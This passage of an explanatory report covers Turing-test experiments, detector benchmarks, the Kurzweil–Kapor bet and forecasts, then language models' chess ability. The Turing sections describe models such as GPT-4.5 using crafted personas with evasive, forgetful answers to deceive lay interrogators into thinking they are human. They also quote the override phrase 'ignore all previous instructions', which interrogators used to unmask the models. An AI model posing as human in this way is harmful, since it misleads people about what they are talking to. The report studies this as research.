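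The models could not choose such behaviour well unaided. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that they can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. The Finnish experiment gives some reason to think newer models can work this out. Segersven and Henttonen described the study to ChatGPT and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed the persona of a Finnish adult aged 18 to 35 who leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and sometimes answers evasively. They used this prompt and added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's. The instruction removed a possible clue for the judges, and Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that it may have helped the model.

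### What untrained interrogators missed

As Turing intended, the interrogators in these experiments were not experts. Their questions were mostly easy. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk and only 12% tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense, or typed a command like "ignore all previous instructions". Few people tried either tactic. Those who did may have been more accurate because the tactics pushed the models away from ordinary conversation, or because they were good interrogators anyway.

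*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that the transcripts contained enough information to identify the machine. It tested software judges on 557 pairs of conversations from the same games. One judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns such as how predictable the words are. GPTZero picked out the human in 89% of the pairs, while the original interrogators did so in 55%.

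| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

The table gives the accuracy of people and of two language models as judges. The persona prompt misled all of them but left GPTZero about as accurate as before. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time against ELIZA, which the two language models recognised every time, so it evidently detects the writing of language models, not machines in general. Hager and colleagues warn that the two language models are newer than the models they judged and may have seen similar output in training.

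Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found the same gap between what text contains and what people notice. They collected short answers about story characters, written by people and by GPT-5. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors told the two apart with 92.5% accuracy. Accuracy had been 98.3% for GPT-4, so the newer model's writing was closer to human writing.

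People were only modestly better than chance at telling GPT-5's answers from human ones. On a scale where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.77 when asked to pick the machine's answer and 0.27 when asked to pick the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks. Jones and Bergen asked interrogators which witness was human, so asking which was the machine might have lowered the machines' win rates a little. This is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues used written answers rather than live conversation.

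This limits what a pass means but does not turn it into a failure under Turing's rules, which require a human interrogator. GPT-4.5 deceived ordinary people for a few minutes, but its conversation still differed from a person's in ways a better interrogator could have detected.

It is less clear how much better a human expert would do. In Jones and Bergen's data, people who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than others. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers but no better at identifying human ones. But using chatbots often is not the same as practising detection. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists, paying interrogators for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback. Until someone does this, claims that a model has passed the test should be limited to lay interrogators.

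Other recent experiments vary the format. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes mixed groups of 17 people and 19 language models, in which every participant was both witness and judge. People still sometimes took models for humans. Machines do worse in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were right 73% of the time, compared with 63% for the best AI judge. A machine that passes in text might therefore fail in speech, which is one reason Turing's choice of typed messages matters.

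### French's prediction

Robert French argued in 1990 that only a machine that had lived in the world as people do could pass the Turing test. If passing means winning at least half of a set of short games, he was wrong, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 did that without a body or a childhood.

Jones and Bergen's data also count against a common version of his argument, because asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies. They suggest this is because the training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. A model can evidently learn to answer questions like these from text alone.

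French's questions about odd comparisons and invented names were more demanding, because the interrogator would compare the answers with those people usually give. A model can write a convincing sentence about love and still differ from most people in rating how well a grand piano would serve as a wheelbarrow. None of these experiments tried that method in a live game.

The evidence is mixed on whether bodily experience helps judges tell humans from machines. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model's answers got the slang and the facts right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. In the Finnish test, judges relied on a witness's physical surroundings or sensations in only 14 rounds, and in those they did no better than chance.

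French may have been right that comparison with a known human pattern would expose a machine. GPTZero works roughly that way. But Zhao and colleagues could separate human and machine answers using punctuation and typing errors, which have little to do with having lived a human life. A machine could in principle learn to imitate both.

### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Many people care about the Turing test because they think a machine that passes must be intelligent. Jones and Bergen now describe it as mainly a test of humanlikeness. Interrogators most often cited a witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation as the reason for their verdicts. One of the most reliable signs of a real person was not knowing something a machine would know.

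ELIZA's results support their interpretation. People judged it to be the human in 23% of games, about as often as they chose GPT-4o, although it understands nothing. Some chose ELIZA because it seemed rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI, and not because it seemed intelligent.

Jones and Bergen nevertheless deny that a machine can win by superficial tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without improving its reasoning, so much of the gain must have come from manner. But manner would not have been enough without the ability to give relevant answers to unexpected questions, which ELIZA lacks. Passing now seems to require both considerable skill with language and a style that hides the machine's other abilities.

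That matters for what the result proves about thinking, but it doesn't change the date of the milestone, because a forecaster had to predict only that a machine would pass the test, not what passing would mean.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Ray Kurzweil's 2002 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, sets much harder conditions for the test. They bet $20,000 on whether a computer will have passed by 2029, with Kapor betting that none will (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

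Kapor's argument resembled French's. He thought that people learn mainly from experience and that a machine could not make up for its lack of experience by reading. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil expected progress to come from reverse-engineering the human brain. Language models learned to converse from text instead, so Kurzweil could win the bet even though he was wrong about how it would happen.

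KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the terms of the bet. A committee appoints three judges and three human contestants, whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. According to the rules quoted on the prediction-market page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, each judge interviews the computer and all three people by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the people.

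In Jones and Bergen's longer games, the interrogator questioned two witnesses at once for 15 minutes, which left about seven and a half minutes for each. An interview under the bet is 16 times as long, so a judge would have time to teach the contestant a game, return to an earlier answer or ask French's list of questions.

The bet's weakness is that it uses only three judges. If each judge independently had a 30% chance of taking the computer for a person, the computer would convince at least two of them 21.6% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³). The ranking makes a lucky pass less likely, but several attempts by different companies would raise the chance of one.

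Kurzweil did not claim victory when the organisers of a 2014 test announced that the program Eugene Goostman had passed. He called it inadequate and expected a long period of dubious claims. Neither Jones and Bergen's experiments nor the Finnish one settles the bet, since none of them followed its rules.

### Forecasts of a longer, expert test

Forecasters disagreed in late 2025 about who would win. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. By the end of October 2025, 525 of them had contributed to a forecast of 85% for Kurzweil's side. A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed two similar questions on Manifold, where people trade with play money, at 52% and 55%. Some of this roughly 30-point gap may reflect doubts about whether anyone will organise a 24-hour trial in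 time, rather than about how well machines converse.

Metaculus asks a related question that does not depend on the bet's deadline, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). In February 2025, the median answer was 4 December 2028. In October 2025, it was 10 May 2029, with half of the probability between November 2026 and October 2033. Jones and Bergen released their preprint between February and October, and the median date moved later by about five months. This is weak evidence of opinion, because there were only about 175 forecasters and many may not have updated their answers. It does suggest that they did not treat a win in five-minute games as a large step towards passing with informed judges.

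Manifold's forecasts have been much less stable. In December 2025, Manifold's *AGI When?* gave 2032 as the expected year for a machine that could pass a high-quality adversarial test, but by May 2026 it gave 2046. The experiments published in those months don't explain the 14-year delay. The expected year is an average, so it can change a lot when traders put more weight on the latest dates. Traders may also doubt that the question will ever have a clear answer.

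Machines may also keep failing a strict test for reasons unrelated to ability. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, pointed out that people might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An expert with two hours to question a machine needs only one reliable giveaway, which could be as trivial as its punctuation.

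## 2023 to 2026: how well language models play chess

Chess engines surpassed every human player, yet they could not hold a conversation. Language models raise the reverse question of whether a machine that can pass for a person in conversation can also play chess at champion level. In this section, a machine passes the Turing test if it wins at least half of its three-party games, and it is a champion if it is stronger than every human player.

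A language model working alone is still far from champion level. OpenAI's GPT-5, which won 59% of its 15-minute Turing tests, plays like an amateur. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the highest-rated unaided model in late 2026, probably plays about as well as a strong club player. A model that can run code doesn't have this limit, because it can use a chess engine.

### How a language model chooses a move

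People record chess games as text, such as "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3", and language models learn from many of these records. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-4's training data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Given the start of a game, a model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, as it does for the next word of a sentence. After the moves above, "d6" and "Nc6" are both likely because Black has often played them.

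An engine stores the board and updates it after every move. A language model has only the text, so it must work out where the pieces are, and it may write a normal-looking move that is illegal. For example, White often castles on the fifth move, written "O-O", but can't do so while a bishop stands between the king and the rook. A model that writes "O-O" anyway has followed a common pattern and lost track of the position. *ChessQA* (2025) cites a test in which models must turn a list of moves into a board position. They often get the position wrong when the list is long.

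Many testers now give the model the current position each turn, usually in a notation called FEN. FEN describes the board row by row, so "3k4" means three empty squares, the black king and four more empty squares. The model no longer has to work out the position from the earlier moves, but it still has to find the legal moves. Squares that touch on the board can be far apart in the text.

Language models make far fewer illegal moves when they are given a list of legal ones. In the tests for *ChessArena* (2026), a small model with extra chess training chose illegal moves 30.7% of the time without a list and 0.2% with one. Some failures come from how a model writes its answer. Without a list, OpenAI's o3 made illegal moves in only 1.6% of its answers, but another 51.1% were in a format that the software couldn't read. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using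 chess* (2026) counts badly written moves as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers. A high rate of illegal moves may therefore partly reflect poor formatting.

Models can also evaluate an impossible position as if it were legal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position with a white pawn on the first row, where no white pawn can stand. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected it, but GPT-5.1 and three other models gave it a normal score. This is weak evidence that the models don't understand the board, since the chess engine Stockfish also scored it.

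Even rare illegal moves matter over a whole game. If each of a model's moves is legal with probability q, and errors are independent, the probability that all of its first 40 moves are legal is q^40. That is 92% if q is 99.8%, but 13% if q is 95%.

Newer "reasoning" models write out their working before they answer, so they can check whether a move is legal and consider the opponent's replies, which is a slow form of search. On a public rating list that uses the scale of the chess website Lichess, GPT-5.2 has a rating of 1072 when it reasons at length and 645 when it doesn't.

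### The highest ratings

That list also has the highest current rating for an unaided general model. The models play one another and several engines with established Lichess ratings. Each turn, a model receives the position, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning. It may try again after one illegal move, but a second illegal move loses the game.

| Player | Released | Lichess-scale rating | 95% interval | Games | Estimated FIDE rating |
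|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 2132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 2040 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 1763 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | no estimate |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 | no estimate |
| Random legal moves | – | 400 | fixed | – | no estimate |

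The table shows each model at its highest-rated reasoning setting, excluding settings with only one game. The last column converts the Lichess figures to FIDE ratings using a survey of players, so it is only a rough guide to how the models compare with human players. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is based on seven wins, five losses and a draw. Its estimated FIDE rating is 750 points below Magnus Carlsen's record of 2882. If that estimate is right, its expected score against him at his peak would be about 1.3%. Dedicated chess programs were at roughly this level in 1983, when Belle earned a US master rating of 2200.

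The models might do worse against people than the list suggests. Its author expects human players to be better than engines at finding and exploiting a model's systematic weaknesses, as Kramnik did in the first half of his match in Bahrain.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, is still rated more than 500 points above GPT-5. It was a completion model, offered by OpenAI for continuing text rather than for chat. Slatton (2023) estimated its strength at about 1800 after it beat one setting of Stockfish and lost respectably to the next, without attempting an illegal move. GPT-4, though better at conversation, had lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead. Slatton suspected that training models to chat had made them worse at chess. Later experimenters got much better play from chat models by showing them a few examples or making them repeat all the previous moves, so the models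 probably had some of the ability, but it was hard to bring out.

### Why the same model gets different ratings

Gemini 3.1 Pro rates 2178 on the Lichess-based list but far lower on two others. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tests models against a player that moves at random. Those that do well enough also play Komodo Dragon, an engine rated on chess.com. Models can ask for the legal moves, and they lose if they make too many mistakes in one turn. In the original experiments, 35 models scored 0% against the random player, and the best rating was 758. By April 2026, according to the automated newsletter The Aggregate Digest, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the project's leaderboard with 1511. The project's *LLM Chess Leaderboard* carries a warning against comparing chess.com ratings with FIDE's.

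*ChessBench* (2026), a summary written by Anthropic's model Claude, reports that a third benchmark rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 in July 2026. The benchmark counts an illegal move as a lost game. Up to 19% of Gemini's games may have contained one, which would lower its rating however well it played otherwise. But the three lists also use different opponents and scales, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 1,000-point spread is due to illegal moves.

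Opponents that imitate people allow a more direct comparison with human players. *ChessArena* tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a neural network that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. On the Lichess-based list, several newer models now rate above Maia-1900, which imitates much stronger players.

### Kaggle Game Arena

The best-known chess contests between language models take place on Kaggle Game Arena, a Google platform. In February, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings. Google was ranking its own models, but the Lichess-based list also puts Gemini models first. The Arena ratings come only from games between language models, so they cannot be compared with human ratings.

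Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, writes that language models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of brute-force calculation. That is true compared with Stockfish, but language models play much better when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that calculation matters for them too.

The Arena opened in August 2025 with a knockout between eight models. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes matches of up to four games, with 2½ points needed to win. The models had no tools, and the software did not screen their moves for legality. *Grok Defeats Gemini On Tiebreaks, Advances To Final Against o3* (Pinhata, 2025) reports that xAI's Grok 4 drew 2–2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the semifinals and won the tiebreak. OpenAI's o3 then beat Grok in the final. According to the news site Chessdom, the organisers based the full ranking on a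 larger set of games played off-screen, with more than 40 matches for each pair of models.

A model could lose a game for making illegal moves, but McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, a column for The Spectator, noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Almost all began with the Sicilian defence. He thought the openings often made sense but called the general standard "woeful". Carlsen, who commented on the final, reportedly put Grok's rating at about 800 and o3's at about 1200. Grok's own estimate of its rating, when asked, was 1600 to 1800.

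### Chess puzzles

Puzzles test single moves, so a model can do well without staying accurate for a whole game. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) has 100 positions, each with one best move according to Stockfish. A program generated new positions for the benchmark, so models could not have memorised the answers. An illegal move counts only as a wrong answer. When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, no model had solved 40% of the puzzles.

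Five human players each tried about 20 of these puzzles. Two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%, and the other three solved 40% to 50%. The players' puzzles were harder than the full set, since models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on them. The best model of December 2025 was therefore probably weaker at these puzzles than all five players, although 20 puzzles are too few to measure any one player accurately.

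A model's puzzle rating can overstate how well it plays full games. In an earlier test, reported in *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4o solved 50.1% of 1,000 puzzles, which earned it a rating of 1790. A later version of GPT-4o ranks below the player that moves at random on the Lichess-based list. Illegal moves probably explain much of the difference. GPT-4o answered 12.7% of the puzzles with an illegal move, and at that rate it would have less than a 1% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row.

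### Transformers that only play chess

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can play very strong chess if it is trained only on chess. In 2024, researchers at DeepMind trained transformers on ten million games, with evaluations of the positions and moves from the chess engine Stockfish. The largest, which had 270 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), learned to predict the value of each legal move, so it could choose one without looking ahead. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess.

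This rating is for fast games on Lichess, so it does not show that the network was stronger than Carlsen. Still, it shows that the limits of general language models at chess are not inherent in transformers. The network did no search during a game, but Stockfish had already searched the training positions, and the network learned to reproduce the results. Like Deep Blue, it could play chess but could not hold a conversation.

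In October 2026 researchers at Princeton released Queen, which joins a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to a small language model. The network reads the position, and the language model turns its output into a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for Queen and 2987 for the engine network alone. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen can explain its moves, which Deep Blue could not, but its playing strength comes from the engine, and adding the language model lowered the rating by about 290 points.

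### Models with access to an engine

A general model that can run code can send each position to the chess engine Stockfish and play the engine's move. This makes it stronger than any human, even if it is bad at chess itself, as long as it copies the moves correctly.

A language model can help to build a chess engine if none is available. Carl Bicknell, a hobbyist, reported in the forum thread *Gemini* (Laight and Bicknell, 2025) that he had used GPT-5 to make his first working engine within 24 hours. He put its strength at about 1800, well above GPT-5's own rating on the Lichess-based list.

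Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had Claude improve existing engines for a 1995 computer with a 200 MHz processor. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software* reports that the rating of Crafty, an engine by Robert Hyatt, rose from 2400 to 3000 with ten seconds per move. A version of Stockfish that Claude adapted to the machine's small memory reached 3100, and almost 3200 with 30 seconds, nearly 400 points above Kasparov's 1997 rating. That gap is large enough to allow for a considerable mismatch between engine and human rating scales.

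Whether a language model that uses Stockfish counts as a chess champion depends on whether the resolution criterion allows any software. If it does, almost any model that can run Stockfish qualifies. But a person who copies Stockfish's moves has not become a grandmaster, and by the same standard the strength belongs to the engine.

### Whether one system does both

GPT-5 is the clearest test of whether a model that passes for human in conversation also plays chess at champion level, because it has both passed a three-party Turing test and played rated chess. Its rating of 1085 is imprecise, but even the top of the interval is far below champion level. Nobody has published a three-party Turing test of Gemini 4 Carbon, and its chess is also well below champion level.

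Hofstadter imagined a chess champion that would rather talk about poetry. No system has yet been shown to play champion-level chess and converse well, both unaided. GPT-5's weak chess is not evidence against his view, because he did not claim that every good conversationalist would be a chess champion.

A general model may still reach champion level, but the record so far is a poor basis for predicting when. On the Lichess-based list, no model overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct until Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached a rating of 1963. A year later the best rating was 280 points higher, but most of that gain had come by February 2026. The 65-point difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon is well within the margin of error.
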